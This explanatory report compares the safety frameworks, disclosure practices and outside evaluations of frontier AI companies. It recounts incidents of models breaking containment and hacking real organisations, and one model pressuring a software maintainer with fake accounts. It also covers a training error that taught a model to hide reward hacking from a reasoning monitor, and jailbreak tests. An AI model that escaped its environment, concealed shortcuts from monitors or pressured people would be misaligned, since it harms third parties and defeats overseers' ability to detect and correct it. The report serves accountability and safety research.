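OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a firmer rule. A model with an ability rated High must have adequate safeguards before release and strong security during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security required at that level. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

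According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, Google requires an internal governance body to approve a safety case before it widely releases a model with critical capabilities. Google also acknowledges that its security measures provide their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. Anthropic's argument about pausing alone is based on a similar concern.

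None of the three gives a figure for acceptable risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published when OpenAI's policy came out, objects that the instruction to "sufficiently minimize" risk would fit any dangerous ability and so requires nothing specific. It also points out that the High level for biology could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic's "strong argument" is just as open to interpretation.

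### Inside the company

If Anthropic finds that a model in internal use could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but the model can remain in use during that time.

OpenAI's rule applies earlier, but to fewer models. A model with High hacking ability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A model that is High only in biology or self-improvement needs security controls and usually nothing more for internal use. Leaving out self-improvement is odd, because a model that does the work of a research engineer is likely to have wide access to the company's systems. Google DeepMind covers this case better, because it extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models past its research thresholds.

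OpenAI has since added stricter practices. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment test that can block a model from internal use, and monitoring of everything Astra does internally, including its written reasoning. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It said it was working on a framework to make this standard practice.

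The companies also differ in which potential thieves of model weights they plan to guard against. Google's new standard for misuse risks starts from RAND level 2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard it now promises to maintain. It argued that dangerous users were more likely to get unguarded access through a jailbreak than through stolen weights, and that the few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much. OpenAI lists principles and controls, such as encryption and multi-person approval, but gives no RAND level that outsiders could check.

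At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help keep it to its mission. Both bodies must approve the decision in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations. The company's leadership can reject them, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision. Outsiders may test models or give advice at all three companies, but they cannot stop a release.

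### Other American developers, and the Chinese ones

The frameworks of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia vary even more, at least in the 2025 versions that METR compared. Meta covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It promises to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk, so a model that merely matched a rival's might not qualify. Microsoft grades weapons, hacking and autonomy as low, medium, high or critical, and leaves the final decision to its executives. Amazon has critical thresholds for weapons, hacking and automated research, and promises not to release a model that exceeds one without appropriate safeguards.

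xAI uses numbers, but they measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on. For example, the model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions in a test. Such a target is easy to check, but a model could meet it and still be very dangerous in the hands of someone who got past its refusals. Nvidia scores each model on its abilities, intended use and autonomy, and examines the higher-scoring ones more closely.

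None of the twelve companies in METR's comparison is Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba are missing, as are the Seoul signatories Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The nearest Chinese equivalent came from a research institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. Chinese companies can use it as a template, but it doesn't bind them.

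### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a company has built a model that gives novices meaningful help with known biological weapons and can find serious software flaws unaided. The company wants to sell access to the model through its own servers.

The three frameworks would probably lead to similar decisions about the weapons. OpenAI would rate the model High, because its threshold is "meaningful" help to novices. It compares that help with the tools available in 2021, so the rating would stand even if rival models already offered as much. Anthropic's threshold differs slightly, requiring significant help with both making and using the weapon. A model that could explain how to grow a virus but not how to spread it might fall short. This may make little practical difference, because Anthropic has promised to keep its current filters either way.

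Under Google's framework, the model could reach the critical level or only the tracked one, depending on how much harm the company expected. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses Gemini 4 Argon separately against each level. A critical rating would require a safety case, and a tracked rating safeguards in proportion to the risk. Either way, all three companies could release the model with filters, monitoring and protected weights, and none would have to stop developing it because of the weapons risk alone.

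The software flaws could lead to very different decisions. Anthropic has no threshold for them, though the ability might count towards its sabotage threshold if the model also worked with wide access inside the company, where it could use flaws to get round monitoring. Otherwise, Anthropic would have to rely on its other policies. Google would have to judge whether the model reached its critical level for cyberattack.

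Under OpenAI's framework, a model that can find security flaws could require anything from no special measures to a halt in development. A model can reach the High threshold by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws, so one that finds flaws but can't turn them into attacks might not qualify. It would be Critical if it could develop working attacks of every severity against "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI doesn't define "many" or "hardened", so whether it must halt development depends on how it interprets those words.

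OpenAI had to make this judgement in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Testers later found that the model could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and use them to run commands on the computer. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and released the model two days later.

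During those weeks OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had also stopped some training for two weeks after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In its September announcement, OpenAI said that safeguards at the Critical level must prevent attackers from using the model and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

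OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. In jailbreak tests, the model refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities and added monitors that can stop unauthorised activity. These are substantial precautions, but the 2025 policy doesn't set a minimum refusal rate. Someone who had read the policy in July could have predicted that a Critical rating would lead to a pause, but not how much work would stop or what would end the pause.

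### Separate documents for policy and law

OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the Frontier Governance Framework as a public explanation of how it meets legal requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework serves as OpenAI's framework under California's law and as a public summary of the one that the EU's Code of Practice requires. Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance documents. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while the compliance documents deal with legal definitions such as California's. Those documents may still cover cyberattacks, even though the voluntary policy has no cyber threshold.

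Companies have practical reasons for keeping separate documents. Laws define risks in their own terms and may apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, while a company may want to cover other models or test new methods. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the risks it considers most important. Separate documents also let a company make ambitious promises without necessarily turning them into legal duties. Some companies might promise less if they had only one document, but separate documents leave outsiders to work out which promises are binding.

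OpenAI's own policy and its legal document define severe harm differently. The policy defines it as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document includes any single incident that involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so an accident that killed 200 people would count under the legal document but not the policy. Yet the legal document's top two tiers for biological weapons and cyberattack use almost the same wording as the policy's High and Critical tiers. OpenAI lowered its threshold for severe harm, as the law required, but not the level of capability at which it acts.

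The documents also differ on development. The one California legally requires OpenAI to follow bars release if the residual risk is unacceptable, and allows continued development and internal use when the risk is acceptable. It does not repeat the rule that OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level, so breaking that rule would not obviously breach the legal document.

If the industry adopts a single framework, it may start from these legal documents. The EU's code names the same four risks as OpenAI's legal document, and every company that signs the code has to address them. Outsiders could then compare companies on at least the legal minimum. Stricter promises, such as OpenAI's halt at Critical or Anthropic's delays when it is ahead, would remain in voluntary policies, and each company writes and revises its own.

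## What do companies disclose, and what can outsiders learn from it?

Outsiders can read a company's framework to learn what it plans to do about dangerous models. To find out what it has done, they need other documents, such as reports on particular models, assessments of the company's overall risk, and notices when something goes wrong. The company writes these too, and mostly decides what goes into them.

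### The parts of a disclosure promise

A promise only to "be transparent" is so vague that a company can hardly break it. For outsiders to check a promise, it must specify six things: what triggers disclosure, what the company must publish, by when, for whom, what it may leave out, and who can verify the result. If any of these is missing or vague, the company can avoid or delay disclosure. If a report is due with every "major" release, the company can call a release minor. If there is no deadline, it can publish the report after people have used the model for months.

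The table applies these parts to five kinds of document. The Risk Report and the Frontier Safety Roadmap are Anthropic's, and the other rows draw on several companies' practice.

| | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Audience and omissions | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | A change of policy | New text and a log of changes | Anthropic: the day it takes effect. OpenAI's legal document: 30 days after a material change | Public; OpenAI has a fuller version for EU purposes | Anyone who compares versions |
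| System card | Release of a model | Tests, risks and safeguards | Usually at release | Public; the company chooses what to omit | Partly, anyone who can use the model |
| Risk Report | The calendar, or a much riskier model | Evidence, safeguards and a judgement of overall risk | Every three to six months; 30 days for some internal models | Public, with marked redactions; full text for some staff | Staff, and in some cases an outside reviewer |
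| Roadmap | A goal met or changed | Safety goals and progress | None for each update | Public, with redactions | Mainly Anthropic |
| Incident notice | The company's decision, unless a law applies | No fixed content | None, unless a law applies | The company chooses | Victims, journalists, invited reviewers |

Small differences in these terms can matter. Under OpenAI's 30-day rule, the public might learn of a looser policy a month after the company started using it. Incident notices have the fewest rules, although they concern the events outsiders most need to know about.

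### System cards

Companies publish a system card with a new model. The abstract of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists tests of the model's safeguards, its honesty, its ability to sabotage work and whether it notices that it is being tested, among other things. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, and describes how each harm might come about, how the model scored and what outside testers did. Google concludes that AI is taking over some parts of AI research but has not significantly sped up the work as a whole. The report also sets out the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control, so critics can challenge them individually.

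Companies sometimes publish a model's card late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. Both explanations depend on which releases require a card, and each company decided that itself.

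The starting date can be just as unclear. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented Google's approach to its safety on 13 October, about two weeks after the announcement. The delay would be different if counted from general availability, or from the model's first use inside Google, whose date outsiders usually can't determine.

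Cards also go out of date as people find new uses for a model. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI promises to update its formal model report if it has reason to think the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds. Otherwise it decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip one if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, an exception that a company that releases models frequently could use often.

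Even an incomplete card gives outsiders something to compare with the framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, saying that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous wording in the Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). The watchdog could make its case because both documents were public.

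### Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmap

A system card describes one model at one moment. A company's overall risk also depends on its older models, the models it uses only internally, and how well its safeguards work together. Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026 to cover all of these. Each report describes the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly available model, plus internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. These must include any model that does large-scale research entirely on its own.

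Anthropic must estimate the residual risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If a model poses a significant risk, the company must acknowledge this even when rivals' models are just as dangerous. It must also revisit its previous report and disclose any safeguards it changed or suspended, any Roadmap goals it missed, and how it decided to use risky models internally between reports. This review may be the most useful part for outsiders, because it lets them compare Anthropic's descriptions with its later conduct. But Anthropic can change a safeguard as long as it reports the change, and outsiders may not learn of it until months later.

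Anthropic's Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company calls them "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments. It promises to try not to lower goals merely because it can't reach them, and it keeps old versions of the Roadmap online so readers can see what changed.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two goals: launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Outsiders could do little to check either claim, since the report was internal and a company can launch a project without achieving much. A goal such as "an outside team will fail to copy the model weights in a month of trying" would be easier to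 check.

Readers can at least notice what is missing. In autumn 2026, Vincent Cheng pointed out on the forum LessWrong that the Roadmap then had no goal for alignment (*Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Anthropic's policy lists alignment as one of the four areas the Roadmap should cover.

### How much do companies disclose overall?

The broadest measure of disclosure is an annual index run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a developer could disclose. The indicators go well beyond severe risks to include training data, computing power, and effects on society and the environment.

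The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM came first with 95, and Writer, which makes AI for businesses, came second with 72. The large American developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, finished around the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that xAI and the image company Midjourney scored only 14. Neither disclosed anything about its training data, its models' risks or what it did to reduce them. The institute concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company values it, since the industry as a whole faces no strong pressure to be more or less transparent.

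The average fell partly because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several existing ones stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Cooperation may also have affected the results. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that seven companies, including IBM and Writer, submitted their own transparency reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, and could have missed scattered information that the companies would have pointed out.

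A high score does not show that a model is safe, because a company could score well by disclosing its energy use and data sources while withholding its tests of whether the model could help someone build weapons. IBM's Granite models, for their part, are not at the frontier. The index is better evidence of how little outsiders know about most developers than of which developer is most careful.

### The incidents of summer 2026

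In July and August 2026, three companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. In each case, a model that should have been confined to a test environment had reached the open internet.

| | Who found it | Time until publication | What the first notice lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI then traced it to its own models | 10 days after the main break-in, 1 day after OpenAI made the connection | Access to accounts on other services; a warning sign from late May |
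| Anthropic, first three cases | Anthropic, in a search of old test records | At least 3 months after the earliest case, 1 week after the search began | Victims' names and most records; Anthropic later corrected its explanation |
| Anthropic, fourth case | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | About 8 months | A full analysis, which Anthropic had not yet done |
| Meta | Unclear; journalists made it public | Unclear; 1 week after Anthropic's first notice | The model's name and the victim's |

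Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion the next day and published a notice on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) called these findings preliminary. A week later it added that the models had also used a small number of accounts on other services. On 20 July, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

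OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) revealed the most important omission on 26 August. In late May, an internal team had seen a model reach the internet against the rules and use an unauthorised message board. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the team's observations were. OpenAI told the public quickly once the responsible staff understood what had happened, but some employees had seen warning signs almost two months earlier. A disclosure deadline that starts when a company recognises an incident would not have shortened that delay.

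Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's notice prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. It went through 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins within a day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Without the search, these incidents might never have become known.

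The search missed a batch of records. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for an upcoming METR investigation, and they included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and reported no other case of similar severity. Preparing for outside review had therefore improved the disclosure before METR reached any findings.

Anthropic also corrected its account of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had been told that they had no internet access and appeared to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had acted recklessly. Anthropic wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on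 the models' written reasoning, and attributed the error to its wish to publish quickly.

Speed conflicts with accuracy here because affected organisations need to know within days, but explaining a model's behaviour may take weeks of experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic both ended up publishing in two stages, and a rule could require this by setting one deadline for the basic facts and a later one for the analysis. The first notice would do less harm if companies reported only what happened, without reassuring theories about why.

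Meta's case became public through the press. Mann cited people familiar with the matter in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, a story in The Information, and Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). CyberInsider reported that Meta had not officially confirmed which model was involved or named the organisation affected. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and asked how Meta contains its models, how it detects unusual behaviour and who may approve tests with weaker safeguards.

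Meta and Anthropic had used the same testing company, Irregular. Irregular said that Meta's case came from the fault it had disclosed alongside Anthropic's announcement. The public therefore knew about the fault for a week before learning that it had also affected Meta.

The known cases are a minimum. If another developer reports nothing, it may have had no incidents, or it may not have looked. Outsiders could tell these apart if companies also published searches that found nothing, including how many records they searched and how, as Anthropic did for its second scan.

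### A mistake that Google published

The Argon report discloses a training error that Google could easily have kept to itself. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to catch "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. This works only if the model writes about its shortcuts. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well, so the model could score better by not mentioning them.

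Google measured the effect in this small run, which was not part of any production model. In the passage that Cheng quotes, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without the error, mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

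Outsiders gained a measurement from inside a leading company, with a comparison run that few of them could have carried out. Other developers can now check their own training for the same error. When a company reports nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning, readers can ask whether training rewarded the model for leaving suspicious content out. The figures come from one small run, though, so they can't be used to estimate how much a similar error would affect a full-sized model.

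### What readers can't see

A report on a model can contain results only from tests that somebody thought to run. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model hide things from a monitor. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the test for it did not yet exist. Anthropic's tests before release also did not reveal misbehaviour as serious as that in the break-ins, because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. Its system cards described only milder forms of the same behaviour.

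Readers also can't judge what a company has withheld, and some of it should stay private. A full account of how a model escaped confinement could help someone repeat the attack. A list of the weapons questions that get past a company's filters would help the people the filters are meant to stop. OpenAI told the product's maker about the software flaws its models had exploited so that the maker could fix them. Anthropic published a lightly redacted record of one break-in but held back the others to protect the victims.

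Tiered disclosure deals with this by giving different audiences different versions of a report, as Anthropic's policy does for its Risk Reports. At least 200 employees see the full text, and other staff with regular clearance see a version with few redactions. The public version may omit material for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, but Anthropic must mark each redaction and try to give a brief reason. An outside reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. For an earlier report about sabotage, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and described the redactions in its public review.

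The arrangement lets someone outside the company check the evidence without exposing it to attackers, but it has a large gap. The duty to obtain an outside review, like Anthropic's promises to delay, covers only models past the threshold for automated AI research. Even for those models, it applies only if the redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. A heavily redacted report on a model that helps people make weapons but falls below that threshold would need no review unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for one.

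Governments can also combine confidential reports from several companies. If an agency had learned of Irregular's fault from Anthropic in July, it could have asked all of Irregular's customers to search their records at once, without publicly naming any victim. A single company's reviewer could not have done this.

Companies could move embarrassing material into the confidential tier by calling it sensitive. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring reviewers to state publicly whether they accept the reasons given for the redactions, and whether the redacted material matters to any disagreement they have with the report. Readers who can't see the evidence would then at least know if a reviewer who had seen it disagreed with the report.

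## What can outside evaluators see, and what have they found?

When a company withholds part of a report, the public has to rely on someone who has read that part. That person's verdict is more trustworthy if the company gave them good evidence and left them free to publish their conclusions.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Outsiders can scrutinize an AI company in three ways. They can test a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. They can review a risk argument, which means reading the company's case that its models are safe enough and judging whether the evidence supports it. They can also audit the company to check whether it has followed a stated standard or its own rules. A good result from one of these proves little about the others. For example, a company could pass an audit by following every step of a weak policy.

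METR mostly tests and reviews. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tried had failed, though it occasionally misread detailed instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were not hard enough to show the limit of the model's abilities, so METR also relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

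A review can fault an argument without showing that its conclusion is false. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim. Reviewers also depend on the company's honesty. After completing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game them.

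Audits are rarer. Anthropic promises to commission one about once a year on whether it followed the main procedures in its own policy, but not on whether the resulting decisions were sound. METR, which some people take for an auditor, wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that audits are difficult partly because companies' claims about loss of control are too general to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, therefore thinks outsiders would do more good by investigating open questions and publishing evidence.

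### The terms of access

Two evaluators can publish the same favourable verdict after doing very different amounts of checking. Seven terms largely determine how much weight each verdict deserves.

| Term | Weak arrangement | Strong arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The public product, with filters on | Versions without safeguards, with written reasoning visible |
| Time | A few days before release | Months, or a permanent presence |
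| Training | Only the finished model | Records of how the company trained it |
| Payment | The company pays and can hire someone else next time | Donors, a government or a common fund pays |
| Choice of evaluator | The company chooses | An independent body chooses or approves |
| Confidentiality | The company decides afterwards what is secret | Both sides agree the categories in advance |
| Publication | The company can veto or edit | The evaluator publishes and can describe any redactions |

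Information about training matters because some faults are hard to find in a finished model. For instance, Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning during training, which taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. A tester who saw only the finished model might have taken reasoning with no mention of shortcuts as a good sign.

When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it could use the model for ten business days and read its reasoning, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee who tracks AI's contribution to research. METR drafted the summary for Anthropic's system card and approved the final text, but Anthropic could edit the draft, and readers can't tell which sentences it changed.

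Anthropic did not pay for that test. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, although companies give it large amounts of free model use. It also has to keep the companies' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

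Anthropic offered much deeper access in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access and publish its risk assessments, and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators too. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators moved into Anthropic and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

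Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared this plan to placing government supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them, and that METR is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

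The criticism about authority is hard to answer. A bank can't ask its supervisors to leave, and they can order it to change. METR can't stay at Anthropic against the company's wishes or order it to change, but it can tell the public what it found. Six people with access to internal tools should find more than a tester who has ten days and a questionnaire.

### How Anthropic's policy provides for review

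Anthropic has put more of these terms in writing than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires outside review only for heavily redacted reports on models past the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic determines whether a model has crossed that threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are heavy enough to require a review.

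Anthropic must then send the report to a reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and ask the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. It may give different sections to different specialists, as long as someone outside the company sees each one. Reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and know how the results can be misleading. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved and their managers may not have relatives, partners or housemates who work there.

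The reviewer has to say whether the report contains enough information, how sound its reasoning is, which main claims they disagree with, and what would reduce the risk further. They also assess the redactions. They must protect secrets such as a model's size and architecture but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

A reviewer can't stop a release, and Anthropic's executives don't have to wait for the review before deciding. Anthropic says that it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

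In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request further reviews and to approve the choice of reviewer, so managers can't simply pick a friendly one. But the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance. A review it requests may be private, and the public might never learn that it took place.

Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment, since no established organisations or procedures exist for this work. So far, Anthropic has done more than the minimum required. Although it had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold then in force, METR still reviewed the report on that model and published a critical assessment.

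### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the government institutes

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves more to the company's judgement. OpenAI will have outsiders test dangerous abilities or safeguards if it decides that a release warrants this and suitable testers are available. At Google DeepMind, an internal body approves safety cases, but the company used outside testers for Gemini 4 Argon, so in practice it allows more scrutiny than it has promised.

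The same is true of OpenAI. Both companies, along with Anthropic and Meta, took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR reported that, except where it said otherwise, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. METR later investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In October it found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The Accord now also commits its signatories to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

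Governments have also made agreements with the companies. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements covered joint research and feedback to the companies, but gave the institute no power to block a model. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models under voluntary arrangements.

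Government testers can be useful even without legal powers. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of a session. OpenAI had also given the British institute versions of its models without the usual refusals. Such versions help testers find out what an attacker could do after a successful jailbreak. Government institutes don't need a company's money and can work with classified information about weapons, but they still need the company's permission to test its models.

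### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post. One section covers misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded in that section that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR asked whether that conclusion was right and whether Anthropic's evidence justified it.

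The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims, several of which work as successive lines of defence. Anthropic says that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that the misalignment it already knows about should do little harm. It considers severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour very unlikely, and it expects misalignment that appears only in certain situations to do little harm. Anthropic argues that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave, though it calls prevention only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is hidden and affects everything the model does.

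Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of the report, under terms that predated the employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions.

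METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it gave a different main reason. METR relied mostly on the first line of defence in Anthropic's argument, that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well.

The rest of the review was critical. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

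A judgement based on limited capabilities goes out of date quickly, because each new model is more capable. METR published its review on 20 October, about three months after the date the risk assessment covered. By then it had tested a newer model, Mythos 5.1. The review supports Anthropic's decision to keep using its July models but offers little reassurance about later ones.

METR had much better access when it reviewed the same report's section on automated research. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought the July models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under the policy, a reviewer who disagrees with Anthropic about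 a threshold can say so publicly but can't make the stricter rules apply.

METR's better access did not give the public better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released the same day, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

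### A damaging result from a government tester

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of the 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

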